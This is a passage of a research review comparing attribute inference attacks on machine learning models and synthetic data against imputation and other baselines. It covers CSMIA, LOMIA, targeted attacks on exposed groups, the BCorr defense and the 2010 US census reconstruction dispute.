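In Jayaraman and Evans's own results for gender on Census19, CAI and CSMIA are each right for 63% of people, compared with 59% for imputation, although they write that imputation outperforms both attacks.

This is a single result, because CAI and CSMIA are the same attack when the model has only two classes. If the model predicts the wrong class for every value, CSMIA chooses the value that gives the wrong class the lowest confidence. With two classes, that value also gives the right class the highest confidence, so CAI chooses it too. The two attacks therefore score identically on Census19 but differently on Texas-100X, where the model has 100 classes.

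CAI is equivalent to WCAI with the assumption that every sensitive value is equally likely. This assumption is nearly true for gender on Census19, where the more common value accounts for 52% of people, so the attack loses little accuracy by ignoring base rates. It is badly wrong for race, where 78% of people share one of the seven values. CAI is right about race only 6% of the time, compared with 14% for a random guess among the seven.

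The true label may explain the rest. On Census19 the label is the income class, and men are more common than women among high earners. CAI uses the label, but imputation as Jayaraman and Evans define it does not. The comparison doesn't include imputing gender from income as well as the other attributes, which would show whether the model contributes anything further.

Memorization is a less likely explanation. The census network was only two points more accurate on its training records than on the test records, so it had probably memorized little. The hospital network had a gap of 15 points, yet CAI did no better against it than the majority guess.

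### Naming the most likely people

Jayaraman and Evans also compared the methods by precision among the 100 highest-ranked people. The results below are for a well-informed attacker with 5,000 auxiliary records from the same population.

| Method | Hispanic patients, Texas-100X (base rate 28%) | Asian people, Census19 (base rate 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62% | 91% |
| Model's confidence | 28% | 5% |
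| Confidence multiplied by imputation probability | 58% | 86% |
| Decision tree using both | 60% | 89% |

Using the model's confidence alone was no better than picking people at random, and combining it with imputation did not improve on imputation alone. In the hospital data, the decision tree could combine both numbers, but it classified patients as Hispanic when their imputation probability exceeded about 0.55, almost regardless of the model's confidence. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that black-box attacks succeed almost entirely because of imputation, although they found that the model contributed more when the attacker had white-box access or little auxiliary data.

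However, their ranking uses only the model's confidence in the true label when the attacker enters the sensitive value, and ignores its confidence when the attacker enters other values. Suppose the model is 99% confident about one patient's operation whether the attacker enters "Hispanic" or "not Hispanic". For another patient, its confidence is 81% with "Hispanic" and 64% with "not Hispanic". Only the second patient's scores give any evidence of ethnicity, but the first patient ranks higher.

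CAI and WCAI do compare the values for each person, which may be why the model's confidence improved on imputation in the accuracy table but not here. The precision results show that this score adds nothing to imputation from 5,000 records. An attacker might still learn more by ranking people by the difference between the confidence scores.

Two methods with similar average precision, say 60%, can also expose different people. The model still puts someone at risk if only the attack that uses it identifies them. Jayaraman and Evans's white-box attack, for example, identified some Hispanic patients whom imputation had missed.

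### Networks of people and documents

A graph neural network makes predictions about the members of a network, such as users of a social media site, from their own attributes and those of the members they are linked to. An attacker can also use these links to fill in a missing attribute, because connected people often resemble each other.

In *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*, Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023) compared two methods that ignore the model with versions that query it. One method fills in random values. The other, feature propagation, starts with random values and repeatedly updates them from neighboring members' values, keeping the known values fixed. In the versions that query the model, the attacker submits the completed records, keeps the guess the model is most confident about, and repeats the process for the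 rest.

Olatunji and colleagues tested binary attributes in data about credit card customers, Facebook users and scientific papers. When the attacker knew none of the sensitive values, methods that did not use the model did slightly better than those that did, by at most 4%. They conclude that graph neural networks generally do not reveal significantly more than methods for estimating missing values.

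This supports the imputation view less than it seems to. Random values are not imputation in Jayaraman and Evans's sense, since they don't use what the attacker knows. Feature propagation updates each attribute separately, so an attacker who knows none of the sensitive values can only spread random ones through the network. An attack that queries the model and still does no better than this is a poor attack, and we can learn little from its failure about what the model contains. The attacks also don't use the true label, which is central to CAI, WCAI and CSMIA.

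The comparison is more informative when the attacker knows half of the sensitive values, because feature propagation then has information to spread. The researchers report that querying the model improved feature propagation by 21% in this case on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, but in their conclusion they attribute the same figure to knowing some of the sensitive values. On PubMed, another citation network, the version that queried the model had the lowest error whether or not the attacker knew any sensitive values. The "sensitive attributes" in both networks are words in scientific papers, so these gains may not carry over to facts about people.

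The researchers also tried the attacks on Texas-100X, linking patients with similar records in a graph. When the training data came from the same population and the attacker knew no sensitive values, random values did 10% better than the version of the attack that queried the model. When the attacker knew half of the sensitive values, the version that started from random values and queried the model did best. The graph experiments suggest that a model can add to what the attacker knows, but the researchers did not compare the attacks with a strong imputation method.

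### An attack without a target model

*Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) infers sensitive attributes without querying a model trained on the target's data. The attacker has an auxiliary network whose members' sensitive attributes are known, and a target network from which the owner has removed those attributes. The attacker trains a graph neural network on the auxiliary network to predict several sensitive attributes at once. Taipan then adapts this model to the target network by guessing its members' attributes and learning from the most confident guesses.

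In one experiment, both networks came from the same part of Pokec, a Slovak social network. The table gives the range of results across three types of graph neural network. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random person with the sensitive value above a random person without it, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Average AUC | Users with every sensitive attribute guessed correctly |
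|---|---|---|
| Random guesses that follow the base rates | 50% | 18% |
| A separate predictor for each attribute | 78–83% | 41–49% |
| Taipan | 77–80% | 50–56% |

Taipan more often gets all of a user's attributes right, but separate predictors achieve a similar AUC, so simpler methods can recover much of the information. Taipan depends on a suitable auxiliary network, and its AUC fell to 51–54% when Song and Palanisamy trained it on one credit data set and applied it to another.

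Song and Palanisamy distinguish Taipan from earlier imputation methods for graphs, which need some of the target's sensitive values. Taipan is still imputation in Jayaraman and Evans's sense, because it predicts missing attributes from known ones using auxiliary data and no target model. Its success therefore cannot be evidence that a target model leaks. The experiments also don't show that a model trained on the target network would leak nothing, since they include no attacker who has both the auxiliary network and access to such a model. They do show how accurately an attacker can infer attributes without that access. If an attack on a model trained on Pokec reached an AUC of 80%, the attacker could have done as well using only a similar auxiliary network.

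## The view that averages hide the groups at risk

Kabir and colleagues accept that imputation often does better on average, but point out that an attacker doesn't have to target everyone. An attack that infers the attribute correctly for 60% of people may be correct for 90% of one small group and 57% of the rest.

Mehnaz and colleagues had already found that their attacks worked better on some groups than on others, for example when people were grouped by gender or race. Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz (2023), in *Model Inversion Attack with Least Information*, looked for the cause but found no factor that consistently explained the differences.

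Averages also hide the risk to individual records in related attacks. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) tested membership inference on Synthpop, a program that generates synthetic data, using the Adult records. An auditor who measured each record's average risk over many possible training sets would have classed 94% of the high-risk records as low-risk. *QueryCheetah* (2024) examined attribute inference against systems that answer statistical questions about a database. The accuracy of its attacks varied by tens of percentage points from one Adult record to another.

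### Why the link with the label matters

Kabir and colleagues attribute the differences between groups mainly to the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label. They measure it with Pearson's correlation, which is 0 when there is no linear relation and 1 or −1 when one attribute fully determines the other. The sign depends on how the researchers number the categories, so only the size of the correlation matters here.

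Suppose a state has 1,000 people in the training data, half of them married and half of them with high incomes:

| | Married | Single |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 375 | 125 |
| Low income | 125 | 375 |

The correlation between marriage and income in this state is 0.5. An attacker who knows everyone's income can answer "married" for the high earners and "single" for the others, and will be right about 750 people. When both attributes split evenly, as they do here, the share of correct answers under this rule is

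(1 + |c|) / 2,

where c is the correlation. The rule is right for 50% of people if the correlation is 0, 75% if it is 0.5 and 95% if it is 0.9. A model that predicts income from marital status and other attributes learns the same relation, and an attacker can recover it by querying the model.

To test whether higher correlation increases vulnerability, Kabir and colleagues drew 19 training sets from Census19 and 19 from Texas-100X, with correlations of up to 0.9. They trained a model on each and ran CSMIA and LOMIA, the two attacks by Mehnaz and colleagues. Once the correlation passed 0.2 in the census data and 0.3 in the hospital data, both attacks became more successful as it rose. In another experiment, they raised the correlation among women in the census data while lowering it among men. The attacks worked better on whichever sex had the higher correlation.

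### Estimating the link from confidence scores

The attacker doesn't know who is married, so they can't calculate the correlation between marriage and income directly. But if most of a state's high earners are married, the model tends to be more confident that a resident has a high income when the attacker enters "married" rather than "single". The stronger the correlation, the larger this difference in confidence tends to be.

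Kabir and colleagues summarize the gaps in a measure they call the *angular difference*. To calculate it for one group, such as the residents of a state, the attacker takes five steps:

1. Complete each person's record with "married" and then with "single", and note the model's confidence score for each version.
2. Discard anyone for whom either version leads the model to predict the wrong income class.
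3. Plot each remaining person as a point, with the "single" score on the horizontal axis and the "married" score on the vertical axis.
4. Fit one straight line through the points of the high earners and another through those of the low earners.
5. Measure the angle between the two lines.

Most points lie in the corner of the plot where both scores are close to 1, and the rest trail away from it. Suppose that the "married" score falls half as much as the "single" score along the high earners' trail, and twice as much along the low earners' trail. The trails then have slopes of 0.5 and 2, and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. With a weaker relation, the slopes might be 0.8 and 1.25, and the angle about 13 degrees.

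The researchers used lines rather than average scores to compare the two income classes because so many scores in both classes lie between 0.95 and 1 that an average would hide the differences in the trails. If there are more than two labels, the attacker averages the angles between all pairs of lines. With more than two sensitive values, the plot has one dimension for each value.

*Correlation Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye, 2021) had already described a method for estimating correlations in a model's training data, although Kabir and colleagues knew of none. The attacker knows how common each value of each attribute is, generates random records from these figures and submits them to the model. The attacker then calculates how strongly each input correlates with the predicted label. With 100 queries to models trained on data about football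 players, the mean squared error of these estimates was 0.073, compared with 0.489 for random guesses.

Creţu and colleagues also developed a way to infer the correlations between inputs, and used them to guess unknown attributes of the players. They divided each attribute into three equally common ranges. Their attack found the right range 49.8% of the time, compared with 46.5% for CSMIA and 35.3% for guesses based only on the attribute's overall distribution. An attacker without an auxiliary data set can therefore get some of the missing knowledge about the population from the model.

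### Ranking the groups

An attacker can calculate the angular difference for each group and use it to rank the groups by how exposed they are. Kabir and colleagues tested such rankings on 51 groups in Census19, divided by state, and ten groups in Texas-100X, divided by the patient's status at discharge. They selected records so that each group had a different correlation, from 0 to 0.5 in Census19 and from 0 to 0.45 in Texas-100X.

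The table compares the attacker's rankings with the actual accuracy of the attacks in each group. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Basis of the ranking | Census19, CSMIA | Census19, LOMIA | Texas-100X, CSMIA | Texas-100X, LOMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular difference | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.93 | −0.92 |
| Auxiliary data set | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.36 | −0.39 |

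The angular difference ranked the states well. It also ranked the hospital groups well, but in reverse, with the most exposed group near the bottom. The researchers count this as a success because an attacker can reverse the list, but the attacker would have to know to do so. Ignoring the sign of the angle would not be enough, because an angle of zero did not mean there was no correlation. Among the states, the angular difference went from −0.33 at a correlation of 0 to 0.71 at a correlation of 0.5.

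The second row shows an attacker who has an auxiliary data set as large as the training data, runs CSMIA on it and ranks the groups by the results. This comparison puts the auxiliary data at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the correlations in the training data but drew the auxiliary data at random from the full census and hospital files. An attacker therefore could not have learned from real census records which states would have high correlations in the experiment.

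### Attacking only the most exposed people

In a targeted attack, the attacker first decides what share of the people in the data to attack, say a tenth, then looks for the most exposed group of about that size.

The simpler version uses a single attribute. The attacker queries the model about a random sample of people and calculates the angular difference for every value of every known attribute. The attacker then picks the attribute whose values differ most on this measure and adds groups, starting with the most exposed, until they make up the chosen share. The attribute picked was state in Census19, discharge status in Texas-100X and occupation in Adult. The attacker then runs CSMIA or LOMIA on the people in those groups.

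The nested version combines several attributes. For each one, the attacker finds the most exposed values that together cover about half of the people. The attacker then keeps only the people who fall in the exposed half on every attribute. If the attributes are unrelated, two leave a quarter of the people and three leave an eighth. The attacker can adjust the last attribute to reach the chosen share. For the most exposed tenth of Adult, the attributes were occupation, type of employer, race and sex.

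The table shows the accuracy of LOMIA as the attacker concentrates on smaller groups. CSMIA's results are mostly within a few points of these.

| Data set and version | Everyone | Half | Quarter | Tenth | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, single attribute | 61.2% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.9% | 73.8% | – |
| Census19, nested | 61.2% | 67.6% | 68.2% | 70.3% | – | – |
| Texas-100X, single attribute | 61.5% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 69.7% | – | – |
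| Texas-100X, nested | 61.5% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 100% |
| Adult, single attribute | 70.6% | 73.4% | 74.9% | 81.7% | – | – |
| Adult, nested | 70.6% | 72.2% | 73.9% | 86.8% | – | – |

Accuracy generally rises as the group shrinks, but on Texas-100X both versions did worse on the most exposed quarter than on the most exposed half. In their instructions for repeating the experiments, Kabir and colleagues warn that the untargeted results on Census19 and Texas-100X may vary slightly depending on which records are randomly selected, though they expect the upward trend to hold.

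### How much of the accuracy comes from the model?

Because Kabir and colleagues set the correlations in Census19 themselves, we can calculate how well an attacker would do by guessing marital status from income alone. In the table, we assume that the states are equally large and that the attacker picks those with the highest correlations.

| Share of people attacked | Average correlation | Guess from income | CSMIA | LOMIA |
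|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.25 | 62.5% | 62.6% | 61.2% |
| Half | 0.38 | 68.8% | 67.4% | 67.6% |
| Quarter | 0.44 | 72.0% | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Tenth | 0.48 | 74.0% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| 5% | 0.49 | 74.5% | 73.3% | 73.8% |

The attacks are about as accurate as the income rule, and slightly worse in the smaller groups. The attacker already knows the incomes, so the model mainly shows in which states income is a good predictor of whether someone is married. This is useful to the attacker, who had no other way to learn it in this experiment, but it describes each state's records as a whole rather than any particular resident.

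The Adult results are more realistic, because the researchers used the data without resampling. The correlation between marriage and income ranged from 0.17 to 0.55 in size across occupations, so large differences between groups occur naturally. But an attacker who imputes from auxiliary data that match the training population does as well as CSMIA when targeting by occupation. For the most exposed tenth, imputation was right 81.5% of the time and CSMIA 81.6%. In the nested test, imputation reached 78%, compared with 87% for the attacks. The imputing attacker used the auxiliary data to choose whom to target, so the two figures may be for different people. Kabir and colleagues reply that a real attacker would rarely have such well-matched data.

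The 87% is also hard to interpret because Kabir and colleagues don't report how accurate the majority guess would be for the same group. About half of the people in Adult are married, but the share may be very different among, say, women in clerical jobs.

The same gap affects their most striking result, the perfect score on 1% of the hospital patients. That group would contain 500 people if the researchers trained on their usual 50,000 records, or about 100 if they drew 1,000 from each of the ten discharge groups. Luck is unlikely to produce a perfect score even on 100 people. The group's makeup is a more likely explanation. The sensitive attribute is the patient's sex, and the attacker selected the group by discharge status, admitting diagnosis, type of admission, race and source of admission. Some diagnoses, such as those related to childbirth, occur in only one sex. If patients with these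 diagnoses dominated the group, anyone who knew their diagnoses could have inferred their sex without querying the model.

### From groups to individual people

A follow-up by Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*, tries to predict whether an attack will succeed on a particular person. The attacker randomly changes some of the person's known attributes to create about 2,000 artificial neighbors, then calculates the angular difference for this group.

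The method worked on the Adult dataset. CSMIA and LOMIA were both about 83% to 84% accurate for the quarter of people with the highest angular differences, compared with about 70% for everyone. On Census19, accuracy for the top quarter was only about four points above the average, and the researchers concluded that the method had failed there.

A method that uses only the training data, which a developer has but an attacker does not, worked better. For each person, it finds people with similar known attributes and the same label. It predicts that an attack will succeed if the share of these neighbors with the person's own sensitive value is higher than the base rate. The predictions about LOMIA were correct for 98% to 99% of people in all three data sets, and those about CSMIA for 88% to 97%.

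If the sensitive attribute splits evenly, the method in effect checks whether a simple form of imputation, guessing the most common value among a person's neighbors, would give the correct value. LOMIA was therefore right about almost exactly the people whose values someone holding the training data could have imputed correctly.

The researchers also picked 100 people from Census19, gave each an equal mix of married and single neighbors, and trained a new model for each person. CSMIA was then correct for 51 of the 100 people and LOMIA for 49. Assuming that each person's own record stayed in the training data, the models had not memorized enough about these people for the attacks to work without information from their neighbors' records.

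### Making the groups equally exposed

One existing defense is mutual information regularization, which Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020) proposed in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The defense adds a penalty during training that limits how much the model's predictions reveal about its inputs. Against attribute inference, the developer can apply the penalty to the sensitive attribute:

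loss = prediction error + β × (information about the sensitive attribute in the model's internal representation).

A larger β gives more protection but makes it harder for the model to learn its task. Kabir and colleagues found that the penalty narrowed the difference in exposure between men and women only when β was so high that the model lost much of its accuracy. Applying the penalty only to the more exposed sex helped a little against CSMIA but not against LOMIA.

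In the follow-up, Kabir and colleagues applied a strong penalty to the records they had identified as vulnerable. The accuracy of both attacks fell to about 50%, but the accuracy of the Census19 and Texas-100X models also fell, from about 80% to 50%. The Adult model fell from 84% to 76%, about what it would score by predicting a low income for everyone.

Methods designed to make models fair did not solve the problem either. Kabir and colleagues trained the Census19 model to have similar error rates for men and women. The gap in CSMIA's accuracy between the sexes shrank only from 12.5 to 11.5 points, and the model became less accurate. For membership inference, *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* shows that fairness can prevent group differences only against limited kinds of attacker. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), some fairness methods reduced the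 risk to particular groups, while others shifted it unevenly.

The researchers' own defense, BCorr (balanced correlation), changes the training data. The developer calculates the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label in each group, then removes records from the other groups until their correlations match the lowest one. In the state with 1,000 people, reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0 would mean removing 250 married high earners and 250 single low earners, leaving 125 people in each cell of the table.

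BCorr reduced the difference in CSMIA's accuracy between men and women in Census19 from 12.5 points to 2.1. It used two-thirds of the original training data, and the model's accuracy changed by less than a point for either sex. The next table shows CSMIA's accuracy with more than two groups.

| Groups | Most exposed group, before | Most exposed group, after | Least exposed group, before | Least exposed group, after | Model's accuracy, before | Model's accuracy, after |
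|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 states, Census19 | 73.8% | 62.9% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| 10 discharge groups, Texas-100X | 72.6% | 59.1% | 55.3% | 51.7% | 75.1% | 75.2% |

BCorr lowered the attack's accuracy in the most exposed group by 11 points in the census data and 14 in the hospital data. Some of the remaining difference between the states is probably noise. The measured gap between the highest and lowest of the 51 results was 10.9 points. If every state were equally exposed and had between 500 and 1,000 records, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 7 to 10 points. *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* found that simply running existing attacks can overstate differences between groups. *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (2026) notes that these differences are especially hard to estimate when the groups are small.

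The defense changes little for the least exposed groups, because CSMIA was already close to a coin flip in the least exposed state and only slightly better in the least exposed discharge group. People in other groups benefit more the further their group's correlation was above the lowest, but BCorr can't reduce any group's correlation below that level. The lowest correlation was zero in these experiments but 0.17 among the occupations in Adult, so BCorr would leave some of the link between marriage and income in every occupation.

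The developer must also choose which attribute to balance. Balancing occupations does not guarantee that men and women are equally exposed, although Kabir and colleagues consider it unlikely to make either sex more vulnerable. A simpler option is to leave the sensitive attribute out of the model, so that an attacker has no value to vary. In their follow-up, this lowered the model's accuracy by 0.9 points on Census19, 2.5 on Adult and 3.9 on Texas-100X.

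## Which guess an attack should have to beat

A defense such as BCorr is worth its drawbacks only if the attack it weakens reveals private information. CSMIA correctly infers the marital status of 70% of the people in the Adult data. Researchers disagree about whether this is a privacy problem, largely because they compare the 70% with the accuracy of different baseline guesses.

### Five comparisons

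A random guess requires only the list of possible values, and the majority guess also requires the base rate. Imputation requires an auxiliary data set. Kabir and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imputation. In *ideal imputation*, the auxiliary data match the training data in every respect, including the base rates and correlations within each group of people. In *practical imputation*, the auxiliary data differ from the training data, either overall or only within some groups. Researchers can also run the same attack on non-members.

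| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | Does the attack pick up any pattern at all? |
| Majority guess | Does it beat someone who knows only which value is most common? |
| Practical imputation | Would an outsider do better with the API than with the data they could realistically get elsewhere? |
| Ideal imputation | Does the attack reveal more than the population's statistics do? |
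| Same attack on non-members | Does being in the training data expose a person further? |

The comparisons usually get harder to beat from top to bottom, but practical imputation can be very weak. In Kabir and colleagues' test on Texas-100X, where half the patients were men and half were women, it guessed sex correctly for 51.6% of them. An attack could beat that and still be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

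The comparison with non-members has a different weakness, since its result depends on the attack. There is no gap between members and non-members if the attack learns nothing about anyone, or if it is effective but relies entirely on facts about the population.

### The same result on Adult, five ways

Kabir and colleagues ran CSMIA and both kinds of imputation on Adult, and CSMIA was right for 70.0% of people.

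| Comparison | Accuracy | CSMIA's margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | +20.0 |
| Majority guess | 52.0% | +18.0 |
| Practical imputation | 65.1% | +4.9 |
| Ideal imputation | 74.5% | −4.5 |
| CSMIA on non-members | similar to members | about 0 |

The last row comes from Mehnaz and colleagues, who found their attacks equally effective on people they had left out of training. They counted this as a second breach, because the model exposed people who had never contributed data to it. Someone who cares only about leaks of training data would conclude instead that the model had leaked nothing.

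An attacker who knows a single fact about the population doesn't need the API here. According to the counts that Mehnaz and colleagues published, guessing "married" for everyone earning over $50,000 and "single" for everyone else would have been right for 24,686 of the 35,222 people in the training data. That is 70.1%, the same accuracy as CSMIA.

Ideal imputation can use this rule too, because Kabir and colleagues give their imputing attacker the true label along with the other known attributes. Jayaraman and Evans did not give theirs the label. The remaining four points of ideal imputation's accuracy must come from the other attributes in the record.

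### When the auxiliary data do not match

Kabir and colleagues argue that an outsider could hardly ever get data that match a private training set group by group. They therefore propose practical imputation as the baseline an attack has to beat, with ideal imputation as a benchmark for judging how serious the leak is. They support this with two experiments on the Adult dataset.

In one experiment, the researchers reduced the share of single people in the auxiliary data from 50% to 10%, while the share in the training data was 52%. They also reduced the sample from 5,000 records to 100. Imputation got much worse as the auxiliary share moved away from the training share. It beat CSMIA and LOMIA only when the two shares were close, and at 20% and 10% it was less accurate than both attacks at every sample size.

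An attacker who knows the true base rate could undo much of this damage. If 10% of the sample is single, the odds of being single are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. In the training data the odds are 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08. That is 9.75 times as high, so the attacker can multiply everyone's imputed odds by 9.75. If the uncorrected prediction gives someone a 20% chance of being single, their odds are 0.25. The correction raises those odds to 2.4, which is a 71% chance.

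The correction works if the single and married people in the sample resemble their counterparts in the population. It can't make up for too few examples, since a sample of 100 that is 10% single contains only ten single people. But marriage rates are public, so the wrong share of single people in a large sample hinders an attacker less than the experiment suggests.

The other experiment is harder for the imputing attacker to overcome. The correlation between marriage and income has a magnitude of 0.44 across the whole training set but varies widely between occupations. Kabir and colleagues built an auxiliary data set in which the magnitude was 0.44 in every occupation. An attacker checking this data set against published totals would find nothing wrong.

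The researchers then compared the methods in the five occupations where the true correlation was above average. CSMIA and LOMIA beat practical imputation in the three most exposed of these, but ideal imputation did about as well as the attacks in two of those three. So an attacker with misleading data could use the model to learn how strongly marriage and income are related in each occupation.

The results on the other data sets are less favorable to Kabir and colleagues' argument. On Census19, practical imputation was right for 63.0% of people, slightly more than CSMIA (62.6%) and LOMIA (61.2%), so by their own baseline the untargeted attacks showed no leak. On Texas-100X, both attacks beat even ideal imputation by about two points. This is possible because "ideal" describes the data used for imputation, not its method. An imputing attacker with too small a sample or a poor learning algorithm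 will miss some of what the known attributes reveal, and the shortfall then looks like a leak from the model.

Another problem is that comparing CSMIA to imputation of either kind doesn't show what the model adds. The CSMIA attacker has the API but no auxiliary data, while the imputing attacker has auxiliary data but no API, so the comparison reflects both differences at once. It is still useful for showing which attacker is more dangerous.

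Jayaraman and Evans define an attacker's advantage as the difference between success with the model and success without it. Measuring that difference requires the attacker to have the same knowledge in both cases. If the attacker knows only the base rate, the attack should be compared with the majority guess, and CSMIA's 18 points on Adult are a real gain. Imputation combined with the API should be compared with imputation alone when the attacker has a good auxiliary data set.

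### How the census attack lost its margin

Francis and his co-author David Wagner trace how researchers came to use stricter baselines. In the 1970s and early 1980s, attacks on published statistics usually recovered values with certainty, so they needed no baseline. In 2014, two separate groups compared their attacks with a guess from the base rate. One was Fredrikson's group, which attacked the warfarin model.

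Francis and Wagner say that the warfarin researchers drew the wrong conclusion, because most of the attack's gain disappears when it is compared with the same attack on patients outside the training data. This is a fair objection to the claim that the model leaked its patients' records, but it doesn't address a warfarin patient's worry that anyone with the formula and her dose can guess her genotype.

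The choice of baseline mattered most in a dispute over the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau publishes tables of counts for each census block, a small area sometimes no larger than a city block. To test its protections, the Bureau reconstructed individual records from these tables. An attacker who knew a person's age, sex and address could then find the matching record and learn the person's race and ethnicity. For 85% of respondents, this worked with an average precision of 75%. The Bureau concluded that its protections were too weak and introduced stronger ones for the 2020 census.

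Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, tried a much simpler attack, guessing that everyone had the race and ethnicity of the majority in their block. This requires only an address, and it reached an average precision of 75% for 98% of respondents and 100% for 11% of them. The original attack revealed nothing beyond this baseline. Francis used data published with the new protections, which did not prevent his guesses. The Bureau did not want them to, since the tables are meant to show who lives where.

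A majority guess is always wrong about people outside the majority. On a block with 90 white residents and 10 others, guessing that everyone is white is 90% accurate but wrong about all 10 others. An attack that is right about 85 of the white residents and 5 of the others is also 90% accurate, but it correctly identifies five people whom the majority guess gets wrong.

*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) considers people who are the only ones of their age and sex in their block. For those outside the block's majority, the majority guess is necessarily wrong, so its precision is zero, and the paper attributes any correct inference entirely to the person's confidential census response. That goes too far, because someone who knew which minorities lived in the block could sometimes guess correctly without the reconstructed records.

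The Bureau's revised analysis, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), uses a better baseline. It measures how much the census tables reduce privacy as the attack's precision minus that of a statistical guess. According to Francis and Wagner, the Bureau excluded everyone in their block's majority. For the rest, it compared the attack with a random guess weighted by the block's mix of minorities. The attack then reached 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or more than 900,000 of 309 million people.

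Francis showed that the Bureau's original figures were no evidence of a leak, but the revised analysis did find a leak in a much smaller group. The Bureau considered comparing the attack's results with those for people whose records were missing from the data, but judged that this would take too much computation.

### A measure with a very strong baseline

Francis and Wagner designed their own measure for organizations that want to publish an anonymized data set, but its baseline would also work for a model. They remove the target from the original data, train the best predictor they can on the remaining records, and use it to guess the target's missing attribute. No real attacker has such data. They chose this baseline because a prediction made without the target's record can't violate the target's privacy, however accurate it is.

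The attacker and the baseline may both decline to guess when they are unsure. The measure combines two quantities: P, the share of guesses that are right, and R, the share of targets about whom there is a guess at all. (Francis and Wagner call R "recall", although it is not the true-positive rate.) With their suggested settings, and as long as R is above 0.0001,

score = P × (1 − (log R / log 0.0001)³).

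An attacker who guesses about a tenth of the targets loses less than 2% of the score. One who guesses about a hundredth loses 12.5%, and one who guesses about a thousandth loses 42%. The researchers then compare the best score of the attack with the best score of the baseline:

loss of anonymity = (attack's score − baseline's score) / (1 − baseline's score).

They regard anything below 0.5 as safe to publish. CSMIA's result on Adult would count as safe against all three baselines, with 0.37 against the majority guess, 0.14 against practical imputation and −0.18 against ideal imputation. Ideal imputation is the closest of the three to the baseline they recommend.

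The threshold reflects a judgment about which risks matter. Francis and Wagner would still call data strongly anonymous if an attack raised precision from 10% to 92% for one person in a thousand, because they think few attackers would bother with such a low chance of success. Jayaraman and Evans, however, think confident guesses about a few people do matter.

A stronger baseline doesn't always make data look safer. Francis and Wagner ran 8,883 attacks on nine data sets in which they had swapped 20% of the values in each column between records. They compared their results with those of the older method, in which the same attack runs on anonymized data without the target and has to guess about everyone. In just over 25% of the attacks, their measure found a risk where the older method had found none. Most of the difference came from letting the attacker decline to guess. With 80% of the values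 swapped, neither method found a risk in any attack.

The baseline can also be too strong if the data contain close relatives or joint account holders. A husband's record may reveal his wife's address or income even after the researchers remove hers, and the measure would then count a leak about the couple as general knowledge. Francis and Wagner recommend removing such linked records or using a predictor that does not memorize.

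### Measures that count what the attacker learns

Templ, Thees and Müller (2026), in *RAPID*, chose a much weaker baseline on purpose. They want to know how often someone with a synthetic data set could confidently infer a fact about a real person, whether or not that person's record contributed to it. Their attacker trains a predictor on the synthetic data and applies it to real people. For each person, the measure compares g, the probability the predictor gives to the true value, with b, the base rate of that value:

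gain = (g − b) / (1 − b).

A person counts as at risk if their gain is above 0.3. Suppose 60% of people are healthy, and the predictor gives three healthy people probabilities of 70%, 85% and 55% of being healthy. Their gains are 0.25, 0.63 and −0.13, so only the person with 85% counts as at risk.

The formula counts people with rare values as at risk at a lower predicted probability than people with common ones. About a quarter of the people in Adult earn over $50,000, so a high earner counts as at risk once the predictor gives a high income a probability of about 48%. At that probability, the attacker would still wrongly guess a low income. Templ and colleagues describe their measure as counting confident, correct inferences, but for rare values it also counts some people about whom the attacker would guess wrongly.

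When they applied the measure to synthetic versions of Adult made with Synthpop, about 72% of people were at risk of having their income inferred. In *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock reached a very different conclusion about the same program, data set and attribute. They ran the same attacks on people whose records Synthpop had used and on others from the same population. With extra weight for rare values, the attacks scored 73.7% on the first group and 72.1% on the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

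The two results are compatible because Synthpop's output reveals a lot about who earns a high income, but almost as much about people who were never in the data as about people who were. When Golob and colleagues ran the Adult records through TabDDPM, a program based on a diffusion model, attackers scored 72.9% on outsiders, similar to their score with Synthpop, but 86.4% on people in the data. A measure like RAPID would not separate these two kinds of risk, while a comparison with outsiders alone would leave out most of what an attacker learns from Synthpop.

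### Real records as a control

*Neighborhood Watch*, published in August 2026, uses something close to ideal imputation to look for leaks in synthetic health data. The researchers tested three programs that create each synthetic record by combining similar real records. Hospitals use a commercial product based on one of these programs, Avatar.

They divided each data set in half and made synthetic records from one half. They then trained two simple predictors, one on the synthetic records and one on the real records in the other half. Each predicted the attributes of the people whose records were used to make the synthetic data, one attribute at a time, using the five most similar records in its training data. The table shows the share of attributes for which the synthetic records gave better predictions than the real ones.

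| Data set | Avatar | SMOTE | Simulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer patients | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| HIV patients in a clinical trial | 88% | 100% | 28% |
| California housing | 78% | 89% | 0% |

Artificial records should not be better than real ones from the same population at predicting a person's attributes. If they are, they probably contain traces of that person's own record. This makes the results for Avatar and SMOTE much stronger evidence of a leak than beating a majority guess by any margin.

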